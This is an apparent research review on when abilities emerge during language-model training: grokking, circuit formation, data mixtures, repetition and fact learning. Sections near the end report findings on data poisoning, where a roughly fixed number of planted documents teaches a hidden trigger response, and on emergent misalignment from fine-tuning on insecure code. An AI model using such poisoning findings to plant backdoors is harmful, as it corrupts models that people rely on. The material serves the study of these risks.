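In grokking, a model memorizes its training examples long before it can handle new ones. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this in small transformers trained to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table was division modulo 97, in which results wrap around so that every answer lies between 0 and 96. The model trained on half of the table's entries and got nearly all of them right in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it stayed near chance for about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to get nearly everything right. This is an extreme case, because the researchers chose settings that would show how long the delay can be.

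The delay depends on how much of the table the model trains on. All the training data here comes from one task, so this fraction is not a share of a data mixture. When models trained on 25% to 30% of a table showing how reorderings of five objects combine, removing another 1% raised the median time to 99% accuracy on the held-out entries by 40% to 50%. If that 1% means one percentage point of the table, the wait is five to eight times as long at 25% as at 30%. The time needed to fit the training entries tended to fall slightly. When models trained on much more of the table, training and held-out accuracy rose nearly together. For one formula, no model generalized to the held-out entries within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. As with a threshold share, more steps might have changed that.

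In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what was happening inside such a model during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it began to generalize after about 10,000 passes through the data. The finished network placed each number at an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers became adding two angles. It used five frequencies, or speeds of going around the circle. When the researchers deleted everything except these five frequencies from the network's output, the loss fell by 70%. Deleting any of the five made the loss much worse.

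Knowing the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. One measure, the restricted loss, keeps only the five frequencies in the output and asks how well the network does with those. The other, the excluded loss, removes the five frequencies and asks how well the network still does on its training examples, which shows how much it relies on memory. The two measures split the run into three periods:

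1. Up to about pass 1,400, the network memorized. The excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the five frequencies played no part yet.
2. From 1,400 to 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses were both flat. But the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, which means that the network was gradually shifting from memory to the circle algorithm.
3. From 9,400 to 14,000, the test loss dropped suddenly. By then the algorithm was already in place. What changed was that weight decay, a rule that shrinks all the weights a little at every step, cleared away the memorized answers that had been interfering with it.

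The jump in test performance came from the cleanup, well after the useful circuit had formed. These networks didn't grok without weight decay or similar regularization.

Grokking and jumps like Pythia's, where no memorization comes first, can occur in the same task. Barak and colleagues saw performance jump on old and new examples at the same time when they trained on a constant supply of fresh strings, and saw grokking when they reused a small set. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training pairs, the delay between fitting and generalizing vanished, but training and test loss still fell sharply partway through training. Memorization can't be the general reason for jumps, because they still occurred when more data removed it.

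Later work supports the view that the delay depends on the set-up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced the delay to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. They produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one that gets the same results with smaller weights. From this they correctly predicted that a network can "ungrok", or return to memorizing, if trained further on too little data.

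Progress measures are of limited use as a warning system. Nanda and colleagues had to examine the finished network to find out which five frequencies to track, and they say they could not predict when the jump would come. Their measures do show that something was building up during the flat stretch, but only in one small network on one task.

### Removing parts and counting the missing ones

Dong's *The Kinetics of Training* is the most ambitious attempt to test for partial credit in language models. If a circuit works only when it is complete, removing one part should destroy nearly all of the ability. If each of K parts contributes equally, removing one should leave a fraction 1 − 1/K of the ability, which is 50% for two parts and 83% for six.

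The test covered seven abilities, including copying, counting and subject-verb agreement, in Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million weights at five checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 16,000. Dong counts 120 combinations, although seven abilities, three sizes and five checkpoints make only 105. In 32 combinations, the ability was present and depended on at least two heads that were each necessary, so the two hypotheses implied different results. Removing one necessary head left a median of 17% of the ability, compared with 100% after removing a random other head. All 32 results fell below the partial-credit prediction. A stricter criterion, set beforehand, required that at most 25% of the ability remain after removing a necessary head and at least 80% after removing a random one. Of the 32 cases, 22 met it, and in the other ten 25% to 48% of the ability remained after removing a necessary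 head.

This result is less decisive than it looks, because Dong defines a part as a head whose removal destroys the ability, so a large drop after removing one is close to true by definition. It may be more informative that only 32 combinations had two or more such heads. The reported p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ also assumes that the 32 results are independent, but many come from the same training run a few thousand steps apart. The test shows what a finished circuit needs to work, which isn't quite the same as showing that an unfinished one gave no benefit during training. By contrast, removing any single head from the larger models, with 410 million and 1 billion weights, barely affected copying at the end of training, which Dong attributes to redundant copies of the circuit.

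A second experiment deals with formation itself. Dong trained small transformers on a version of sparse parity in which the relevant bits lie within a short window. The networks first learned some of the parts one at a time, each to completion, and then had to learn a task with more parts. If there is no partial credit, the wait should depend only on how many parts are still missing. With three missing, the median waits were:

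| Parts in the task | Parts already built | Median steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4,550 |
| 4 | 1 | 6,225 |
| 5 | 2 | 5,412 |

The longest wait was only 1.37 times the shortest, and with four parts missing, the medians differed by a similar factor. But learning a whole circuit from nothing took about 13 times as long for the largest circuits as for the smallest. This pattern matches the hypothesis, and a mathematical proof rules out partial credit in this task.

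The measurements are rough, however. Each cell of the grid had 8 to 16 seeds, and the 95% intervals for the three medians in the table all include the range from 1,275 to 8,050 steps, so the waits could be equal or could differ several-fold. Dong also had to mix in practice on old skills, because the built parts decayed without it, but the practice slowed some of the runs. After correcting for this, the waits with fewer parts missing still differed by a factor of up to 1.86. The standard window held five bits, so the five-part task had no irrelevant bits to rule out, which may have made it easier than it should have been.

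### A shortcut in one of the tasks

Dong used a second artificial task to measure how much each extra part adds to the wait, but the task turned out to have an easier solution than the intended one. The sequences consist of numbers from 0 to 63. At certain positions, the next number is the sum of the K numbers before it, wrapping around at 64. The intended solution requires reading all K numbers, so a larger K should mean a longer wait.

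Suppose K is 3 and the sequence runs 5, 9, 2. The next number is 16, and if the rule applies again, the one after that is 9 + 2 + 16 = 27. But 27 is also 2 × 16 − 5. Whenever the rule applies twice in a row, subtracting one sum from the other gives

next number = 2 × (last number) − (number K + 1 places back).

This takes only two numbers, regardless of K. To find out which solution the networks had learned, Dong tested them at positions where the rule had not applied at the previous position. The shortcut gives the wrong answer there, while the sum still gives the right one. With K = 2, the networks did 94% as well there as elsewhere, so they had learned the sum. With K = 3 they did 11% as well, and with K = 4 only 3%, which is about chance.

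The waits support the same conclusion. They were 300, 1,738, 1,175, 938 and 962 steps for K from 2 to 6. If each added part had kept multiplying the wait, as it seemed to from K = 2 to K = 3, the wait at K = 6 would have been around 300,000 steps. Dong had first suspected that the networks were passing through a stage of partial sums, but tested for one and found none in any of eight seeds.

Dong therefore withdrew the estimate from this task, which was that an extra part multiplies the wait by about 5.8, or adds 1.75 on a logarithmic scale. It had compared the time to learn a shortcut with the time to learn a true sum. The remaining estimate comes from the parity task, where an extra part multiplied the wait by at least 11. But the paper still uses the withdrawn estimate in places. The caption of the figure that sums up these tests gives 1.75 as a measured result, the opening derivation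 also lists it, and a later argument uses the 5.8 to show how much less an extra part lengthens the wait when partial credit exists.

The shortcut also affects Dong's evidence on whether the wait is a matter of luck. Over 60 seeds per setting, waits were nearly identical on easy versions of the summed task. On the hardest versions, they were spread out almost as they would be if the jump had the same small chance of happening at every step. That seems to conflict with the steady hidden progress that Barak and colleagues found. Dong argues that gradient estimates from small batches are too noisy to reveal the faint signal at any one step, so chance fluctuations decide when the jump comes. This is plausible, but the hardest versions had K = 3, where the networks were learning the shortcut. Dong still claims that chance plays this role, but no longer ties the claim to a particular number of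 parts.

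## Varying the training data and measuring the effect

If a jump in ability happens when the last part of a circuit forms, training on more text that uses the circuit's parts should make the jump happen earlier. Researchers test this by training several models on different data and comparing when the ability appears. The main difficulty is that changing one property of a data mixture usually changes others too.

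### What varies and what has to stay fixed

Experiments on data and timing have mostly varied five properties:

- the share of relevant data
- repetition within a document, such as a name that recurs on the same page
- repetition across training, where the model meets the same document or fact many times
- diversity, the number of different tasks, facts or categories
- reliability, how often a pattern holds when the text gives it the chance to

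Share is hard to isolate because, at a fixed training length, a higher share also means more exposures. If a run has D tokens in total and a share r comes from n documents of L tokens each, the model sees each document rD/(nL) times. Here are five possible runs with 1,000-token documents:

| Run | Total tokens | Share | Relevant tokens | Distinct documents | Exposures to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
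| A | 10 billion | 1% | 100 million | 10,000 | 10 |
| B | 10 billion | 2% | 200 million | 10,000 | 20 |
| C | 10 billion | 2% | 200 million | 20,000 | 10 |
| D | 5 billion | 2% | 100 million | 10,000 | 10 |
| E | 20 billion | 1% | 200 million | 10,000 | 20 |

Comparing runs A and B doesn't separate the effect of the share of relevant text from the effect of the number of exposures per document, because both double. Run C keeps the exposures per document at 10, but its relevant text is twice as long and more varied. Run D doubles the share without adding relevant text, but it has to halve the length of training to do so. The useful comparison is between B and E. If both models acquire the ability after, say, 12 exposures to each document, then the number of exposures matters and the share doesn't.

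Raising one source's share of the data shrinks the share left for everything else. Going from 1% to 2% removes only about 1% of the other data, but going from 30% to 60% removes 43% of it, and the experimenter has to decide which sources shrink. Batch size and passage length should stay the same, since changing either can shift when the jump occurs even if the text is the same.

### Batch size and passage length

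Aoyama and colleagues measured how much batch size and passage length change when induction heads emerge. They trained two-layer models with 50 million weights on a billion tokens of English web text. In one series they varied the batch from 4 to 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, and in another they varied the passage length from 4 to 2,048 tokens with 16 passages per batch. They gave each model a repeated random sequence and scored how strongly its best head attended from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence. They defined the emergence point as the start of the rise in that score.

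Larger batches make induction heads appear after fewer steps, but they had no clear effect on how steep the rise was. Longer passages made the rise start earlier and made it steeper. Induction heads never formed with passages of 16 tokens or fewer, more than 95% of which contained no repeated pair of tokens.

The researchers then fitted a formula to 35 models, including larger ones of their own and six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights:

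U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

U is the number of steps before induction heads start to form, B is the number of passages per batch, and C is the number of tokens per passage. Doubling the batch size cuts the steps by 23% but raises the total tokens needed by 55%. Doubling the passage length cuts the steps by 35% but raises the total by 30%. Adding model size to the formula did not improve it.

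For Pythia, B is 1,024 and C is 2,048. The numerator is about 574,000 and the two terms in the denominator are about 13 and 113, so U is about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. That is well before the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues reported, though part of the gap may be because U dates only the start of the rise.

The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986, which makes the formula look more precise than it is. The number of tokens is U × B × C, so the batch size and passage length, which the experimenters chose, appear on both sides of the comparison. When they predicted steps for models left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation. Six settings that they ran with three seeds each show the size of the errors:

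| Passages per batch | Tokens per passage | Observed steps | Steps from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 |

The formula is off by more than a third in the worst case. It is accurate enough to show that a change of batch size could explain a large shift in timing, but too rough to serve as the control in an experiment where the data might move the jump by 20%. Such an experiment needs its own control runs with the same settings.

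The formula's predictions are least accurate for the longest passages, where doubling the length from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens barely sped up emergence. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that longer passages speed up emergence by putting more tokens into each step and containing more repetition, but also slow it down by giving a head more positions to search. If the first two effects level off, the slowdown could outweigh them, and the formula would stop working.

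### Repeated pairs of tokens

Longer passages contain more repeated pairs, so Aoyama and colleagues also varied only the percentage of passages with a repeat. More repetition made the rise steeper (rank correlation 0.93, p = 0.002) without significantly moving its start. When only 30% of passages contained a repeat, induction heads did not form within the billion tokens of training.

So in natural text, the number of tokens per step seemed to determine when the heads started to form, and repetition affected how quickly they then strengthened.

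The researchers split repetition into two parts because checking only whether a passage contains a repeat is a crude measure. Frequency is the fraction of tokens that have already occurred in the passage. Reliability is the fraction of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens have occurred before, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A is again followed by B and the second E by F, but the second B is followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows the last F. The reliability is therefore 2 out of 4, or 0.5.

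They generated text with 60 combinations of frequency and reliability, based on real statistics of which token follows which, and trained a model on each. The number of repeated pairs alone did not determine whether induction heads formed. They formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 but not with the values swapped, although 9% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. This makes sense because at a reliability of 0.1, a head that copies is wrong nine times out of ten and does little to lower the loss.

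The fitted boundary between success and failure is

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

The required reliability is about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01, 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1, and 0.16 at a frequency of 0.9. These numbers probably don't carry over to ordinary text. Based on the passage lengths at which heads formed in natural data, Aoyama and colleagues guess that the limits there are a frequency of 0.1 to 0.2 and a reliability of 0.1 to 0.15. At those frequencies, the formula gives a required reliability of about 0.3 or more.

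The last set of models, trained on fully artificial languages, shows when properties of the data other than repetition matter. When repetition was frequent and reliable, induction heads formed whether or not words fell into categories and whether or not some words were much more common than others, but they never formed when there was very little reliable repetition. Near the boundary, at a repetition frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, they formed only in the language that had both categories and the skewed word frequencies of natural language. If the next word did not depend on the current one, even the highest level of repetition did not produce heads with the right attention pattern, although other measures showed some copying.

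### Repetition and the length of the flat stretch

Repetition has a much clearer effect on timing in artificial tasks. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that sees T random vectors, each of d numbers, and must output a fixed linear function of one of them. The model has to learn both the function and which vector to read. At first it spreads its attention evenly, so the right vector gets only 1/T of the attention and the model learns the function slowly. The attention gets no useful gradient until the model has learned something about the function. Progress on each then speeds up the other, and the loss drops suddenly.

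From the equations for this feedback, the researchers derived a wait roughly proportional to T√d. In simulations, where R is the number of times the relevant vector appears in the sequence, the flat stretch lasted

1.51 × T^0.99 × d^0.49 / R^0.99.

Showing the relevant vector four times therefore helps about as much as cutting the sequence to a quarter of its length. In an ordinary two-layer transformer, the exponents on T and R fell to 0.80, so four appearances would cut the time before the capability emerges to about a third.

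Repetition across training also helped at first, for a different reason. When the same vector was relevant in many of the sequences, the model learned first how the function acts on that vector. This gave attention a signal to learn from, which sped up learning for all the other vectors. In the long run, however, the repeated data slowed learning.

The same group then tried a task that calls for an induction head. The model reads a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys and must give the matching value. Doubling the number of pairs made the ability take almost five times as long to appear. Repetition within the sequence made it appear up to four times sooner, and favoring two of the tokens across training made it appear up to twice as soon, even on test sequences with no repetition. But with too much repetition, some models learned to pick the most frequent value in the list,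 which fails when nothing repeats. If the test data had all been repetitive, this shortcut would have looked like early emergence.

These results seem to conflict with those of Aoyama and colleagues, who found that repetition changed how steeply the capability rose but not clearly when the rise began, and that longer passages made emergence happen earlier. Zucchet and colleagues dated emergence by when accuracy reached 5%, so a steeper rise would also count as an earlier one, but that is unlikely to account for a fourfold difference. The difference between the tasks is probably the bigger reason. Lengthening the sequence in the key-value task only adds distractors, whereas in natural text it also adds repeated pairs to learn from.

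### Bursty sequences

Much of this work goes back to Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They asked why language models develop in-context learning, the ability to learn a new task from examples in the prompt without changing their weights, when nobody trains them to do so. They hypothesized that it comes from the way natural data clusters. For example, a rare name is unlikely to appear on a given page, but if it appears once it will probably appear again.

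The models were given eight handwritten characters, each followed by a numerical label, and then had to label a ninth. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either memorize the labels or look back through the sequence. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times. In the others, the researchers drew characters at random. The test used characters that weren't in the training data and gave them new labels, so memorized labels didn't help.

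The larger the share of bursty sequences, the better the models learned from context and the worse they memorized. At a fixed 90% share, raising the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. Chan and colleagues found that the model with 1,600 characters memorized much more slowly even after the same number of exposures per character, so fewer exposures to each character don't fully explain its poorer memory. Most mixtures produced one ability at the expense of the other. Both were strong only when some characters were much more common than others, with frequencies close to those of words in natural language.

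Those runs lasted 500,000 steps, which was too short to show the whole effect. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) trained models for much longer in the same setting. Memorization slowly replaced in-context learning while the training loss kept falling, even though the models could have solved every training example by looking back through the sequence. A data mixture can therefore produce an ability that later training removes, so the mixture's apparent effect depends on when the researchers stop training.

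### Diversity of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the diversity of training tasks while holding the amount of training fixed. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers that determined how inputs map to outputs. The model saw up to 16 noisy examples from one task and had to predict the next output. It could do this by identifying which training task the examples came from, or by ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any task, including new ones.

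Every model trained on 128 million sequences, so more tasks meant fewer sequences for each, from 125,000 with 1,024 tasks to about 3,900 with 32,768. Models trained on few tasks relied on their training tasks and failed on new ones, while models trained on many behaved like ridge regression. Performance changed gradually with the number of tasks, but the effect of extra training reversed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More sequences per task made predictions less like ridge regression a little below the threshold and more like it above. Doubling the batch size and doubling the number of steps gave the same threshold. A smaller model had a lower threshold, which did not move when the model trained four times as long.

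This is good evidence that the threshold does not just reflect when training stopped. It does depend on the model and the training method. Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging a small model raised the threshold and that weight decay lowered it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift from memorizing to generalizing across several other tasks.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) offer an explanation based on a different artificial task, where the model predicts sequences generated by one of K random processes. They found two thresholds for K. Below the first, a memorizing circuit forms before the general one can. Between the two, the model generalizes for a while and then memorizes. This delay grows steeply as K approaches the second threshold, so even a long training run could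 end before the model memorizes. Above the second threshold, which they attribute to limited capacity, the model can't store all the processes and goes on generalizing indefinitely.

Above the first threshold, the general solution appeared suddenly at a step that did not depend on K, so diversity determined whether the ability appeared but not when.

Other kinds of diversity can make the jump come sooner. *Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* (2024) trained a model to work out from examples which of four words to pick. On this task alone, the flat stretch lasted more than 180,000 steps. Mixing in an easier version with two words shortened it to 3,200. The likely reason is that the easier task builds parts that the harder one also needs, which extra random processes of equal difficulty don't do. In a mixture experiment, the data that replaces some of the relevant data can therefore affect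 when the jump comes.

Task diversity also depends on how different the tasks are, as well as how many there are. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied these two factors separately in 480 models. Some models handled new tasks of the kind they had trained on but failed on tasks outside that range. Models generalized outside it only when the training tasks were both numerous and different enough from one another.

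### The order of skills across mixtures

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* that models trained on different data mixtures still learn skills in a fairly stable order. They tested checkpoints from four open model families, Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360, on 91 simple tasks. Some tasks were single operations, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form, and others combined several, such as doing that and then capitalizing the result. They counted a skill as having emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%.

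Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which the two models learned skills averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, then simple changes to text, then translation and factual knowledge, and finally multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning. The most relevant pair is Amber and Crystal, two LLM360 models with 7 billion weights each. Amber trained mainly on natural language and Crystal on a mixture with much more code, and their orders had a correlation of 0.87.

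Model size seems to matter at least as much as data. The OLMo-2 model with 1 billion weights had a correlation of only 0.72 with the 13-billion-weight version, but 0.92 with a Pythia model of about its own size trained on different text. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found a similar regularity in the more basic task of predicting words. In more than 1,400 checkpoints, across two datasets and three architectures, models first predicted words by overall frequency and then by longer and longer runs of preceding words.

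The average correlation of 0.81 depends on dating each skill by when it reached a fixed accuracy level. When Liu and colleagues instead used the point where a skill reached half of the model's own best score, the average fell to 0.53, and the correlation for one pair was below 0.1. They argue that this rule is misleading for weak models, which can reach half of a poor score early. But the fixed level makes two models that fail at the same hard tasks look more alike, because skills that a model never learns all tie for last place. Contrary to expectation, a combined task emerged before at least one of its parts in 22 of 76 comparisons.

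All these mixtures contain a lot of ordinary text, so the result doesn't cover extreme mixtures. It also describes only the order in which models learn capabilities, not when they learn them. Two models can both learn copying before translation but learn translation hundreds of billions of tokens apart.

### Share or count

The best evidence on whether the share or the number of relevant documents matters comes from research on data poisoning, where someone plants documents in the training text to teach a model a hidden response to a trigger phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Roughly the same number of planted documents was enough to teach the response at every size, even though the larger models trained on proportionally more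 text, which made the planted share more than twenty times smaller for the largest models than for the smallest. The response also appeared at a similar point in training, measured by how many planted documents the models had trained on. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the data.

Bigger models learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution. But models of the two smallest sizes were also trained on half and double the usual amount of text, with similar results. The number of examples therefore seems to matter more than their share of the training data, even when model size doesn't change. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, gave the same result.

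When Souly and colleagues packed many planted documents into the same batches, the model needed more of them. They suspect that the effect depends on the number of separate training steps that include the material, so even the document count may be only a proxy. If they are right, run B in the earlier table, with its denser exposures, would be slightly less efficient per exposure than run E.

The share of relevant examples in the mixture probably matters more for copying and similar abilities than for responding to a trigger phrase. A trigger phrase occurs nowhere else in the data, so the remaining text gives no evidence for or against the response. But that text does contain unreliable repeats, and each one is evidence against copying, so adding more of it lowers the average benefit of an induction head.

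### Diluting bad data in fine-tuning

Dilution is also tested by studies of emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. These studies compare finished models, so they show whether the behavior appears at a given share of bad data, but not when it appeared during training.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied how many were bad. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for insecure code it took 75%. Because the total was fixed, the results can't show whether the threshold for health advice depends on the percentage of bad examples or their number, which was 1,500 at 25%. The researchers also tracked an internal feature linked to toxic characters. With 5% bad data, this feature's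 activity had already risen substantially while the misalignment score was still zero, so part of the apparent threshold came from how misalignment was scored.

How researchers ask the questions can matter even more. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat. On standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the prompt asked for the answer in a code-like format, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. Some misalignment appeared under this format even with 5% insecure code. The benign data had mostly taught the model in which contexts to behave well, and the standard test would have missed the remaining misalignment.

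Individual questions also had very different curves, which the average hid. On some questions, misalignment appeared abruptly above a certain share, while on others it peaked at an intermediate share and then declined. The peak and decline held up when Dubiński and colleagues trained six models with different seeds at each of three key shares.

Misalignment also depends on which bad examples a dataset contains. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing 20% of them can lower the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which 20% is selected. Two datasets with the same number and share of bad examples can therefore produce models whose misalignment rates differ by 15 percentage points.

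## Testing for a minimum share of data: learning facts

A roughly fixed number of planted documents can teach a model a trigger phrase, even when they make up a tiny share of its training text. Learning ordinary facts, however, seems to depend on their share of the data. Gu and colleagues found that a model can train on a fact hundreds or thousands of times without learning it if the facts make up too small a share. They also tested whether models failed at low shares only because the training runs were too short.

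### Invented biographies in web text

The researchers invented people, each with a name and five facts: a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. A program picked the facts at random, so a model couldn't infer one from another and had to store each of them. The wording and order of the sentences changed each time a biography appeared. The rest of the training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. Each model trained on the biographies many times but on any given web page only once.

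To test recall, Gu and colleagues gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "Maria Ellen Ford was born in", and let it write the most probable continuation. An answer counted only if every token was right, which can make gradual learning look sudden, but the validation loss also changed abruptly.

They used the Pythia design at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. The two main tests of the share used 32 billion training tokens per run:

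| Model size | Biographies | Recall at low shares | Recall at higher shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million weights | 320,000 | near zero up to 25% | improves steadily above 30% |
| 410 million weights | 1.28 million | near zero up to 30% | about 80% at a 40% share |

The evidence for the largest models is much thinner, because the runs with 2.8 billion weights used only 2 billion tokens and those with 6.9 billion used only 1 billion.

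A similar threshold appeared when the model had to calculate the slope of a line from two points. Memorizing individual answers is a poor way to solve that task, so the effect probably isn't limited to isolated facts. But this is only one simple kind of calculation, and most of the study is about recall.

### "Never" and "not yet"

Because a lower share also means fewer exposures to each biography, Gu and colleagues tested whether the models at 20% only needed more time. Recall stayed near zero in both models they trained for longer. The 70-million-weight model trained for 16 times as long, on 512 billion tokens, and saw each biography about 3,000 times. The 410-million-weight model trained for four times as long, on about 128 billion tokens, and saw each biography about 200 times.

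In these runs, the number of exposures can't explain the difference in recall. At a 40% share, the larger model would have seen each biography only about 100 times in its original 32 billion tokens, and it recalled about 80% of the facts. At 20%, it saw each biography twice as many times but recalled almost nothing. For the smaller model, 32 billion tokens at a 30% share come to about 280 exposures, roughly where recall began to improve, while 3,000 exposures at 20% were not enough.

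The researchers also measured how many training steps a model needed to reach a target accuracy at different shares r. If the model needed a fixed number of exposures, the number of steps would be proportional to 1/r, so halving the share would double it. Under a steeper power law, halving the share would multiply the number of steps by a larger constant. The measured number of steps grew faster than a power law as the share fell, and apparently faster than an exponential in 1/r. An exponential multiplies the number of steps by the same factor each time 1/r goes up by one, for example when the share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and then to 1/4. If that factor were 5, reducing the share from 1/2 to 1/5 would require 125 times as many steps, compared with 2.5 times as many if the model needed a fixed number of exposures.

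This is what one would expect near a true threshold, where the wait becomes infinite. But a very steep curve that stays finite could look the same over any range of shares that researchers can practically test. The fit can also only use runs that reached the target, which are scarce where the two possibilities differ most. For the 70-million-weight model, 16 times the training made no visible difference, which is good evidence that it would never learn the facts in practice. The evidence is weaker for the 410-million-weight model, which might still learn them with more than 200 exposures.

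In an older experiment, a low share of useful data seemed to delay learning rather than prevent it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on one token of useful facts for every seven tokens of junk, a share of 12.5%. They compared these models with ones that saw each fact 100 times and no junk. The models trained on the mixture stored about 20 times less useful knowledge after 100 exposures to each fact, 3 times less after 300, 1.5 times less after 600 and 1.3 times less after 1,000. Junk made learning much less efficient, but a low share of useful data doesn't always block it. Whether it does may depend on what the rest of the text contains.

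### Where a limited model gains most

The biographies would easily have fit in these models. If the attribute lists were as long as Allen-Zhu and Li's (67,200 birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers), the five facts about one person would come to about 47 bits, or 15 million bits for 320,000 people. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a well-trained model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, and *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports about 2.2 for small transformers. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 70 million weights can hold 140 million bits, nearly ten times what the biographies need. The 1.28 million biographies would take up about 7% of the larger model's capacity.

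Gu and colleagues therefore attribute the threshold to competition for the model's capacity, which they define as the amount of information, in bits, that a trained model can carry about its data. Web text also contains far more information than a small model can store, so anything the model stores about the biographies uses capacity that could have gone to web text. The researchers ask how an ideal learner would divide its capacity, a problem that resembles packing a knapsack of limited size with the most valuable items.

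Suppose the total capacity is M and the biographies have a share r of the data.

1. All biographies are equally common and the facts are unrelated. Each unit of capacity spent on them therefore lowers the loss on biographies by the same amount, g, until the model has stored them all.
2. Web text has diminishing returns, because the model learns the most useful patterns first. The loss on it follows a power law, C + A·M^(−α), where C, A and α are positive constants. One more unit of capacity lowers this loss by about αA·M^(−α−1), which shrinks as M grows.
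3. Training minimizes the loss on the whole mixture, so a gain on biographies counts with weight r and a gain on web text with weight 1 − r. Moving the first unit of capacity from web text to biographies pays off only if

r·g > (1 − r)·αA·M^(−α−1).

The threshold is the share at which the two sides are equal:

r/(1 − r) = αA·M^(−α−1)/g.

Suppose a model has 100 units of capacity, and the biographies need 10 of them. Each unit used for biographies lowers their loss by 5 thousandths of a nat, and the last unit used for web text lowers the web loss by 2 thousandths. When biographies make up 20% of the data, a unit lowers the overall loss by 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 thousandths if used for biographies and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 if used for web text, so the ideal learner stores no biographies. At 30%, the reductions are 1.5 and 1.4, and storing biographies becomes worthwhile. The two reductions are equal when r/(1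 − r) = 2/5, where r is the biographies' share of the data, so the threshold is 28.6%.

Above that share, an increase of less than three percentage points takes the learner from storing almost no biographies to storing all of them. The second unit of capacity improves performance on biographies as much as the first, and taking it from web text raises the loss there only slightly more. With α = 0.283, taking the tenth unit raises that loss by about 14% more than taking the first, so the learner stores all the biographies once their share reaches 31.4%.

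The 410-million-weight models fit this picture quite well, given that the tested shares were ten percentage points apart. The 70-million-weight models fit it less well, because the same calculation gives them a transition only about three percentage points wide, and their steady improvement looks more gradual than that. Real training probably falls short of the ideal in ways that make the transition more gradual.

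The jump also depends on all the facts being equally common. If some people appeared ten times as often as others, the model would start storing facts about them at a much lower share of the data, and average recall would climb gradually as each group passed its own threshold. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) builds a theory of how many kinds of data compete for a model's capacity. It assumes that skills within each kind follow a power law, with a few very common skills and a long tail of rare ones. In this theory, common skills overlap across domains, while rare ones compete for the remaining capacity. Facts in real encyclopedias are closer to this distribution than to equally common biographies, so the sharp jump that Gu and colleagues found is a poor guide to how average scores on real facts would behave.

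### Why larger models need a smaller share

A larger model has already picked up the most useful patterns in web text, so its last unit of capacity does less there and the biographies need a smaller share to compete. The threshold value of r/(1 − r) falls in proportion to M^(−(1+α)), which for small shares means that the threshold share itself follows a power law. With α = 0.283, doubling the capacity divides it by 2.4, and multiplying the capacity by ten divides it by 19. In the made-up case:

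| Capacity (units) | Gain from the last unit on web text (thousandths of a nat) | Threshold share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 28.6% |
| 200 | 0.82 | 14.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.1% |

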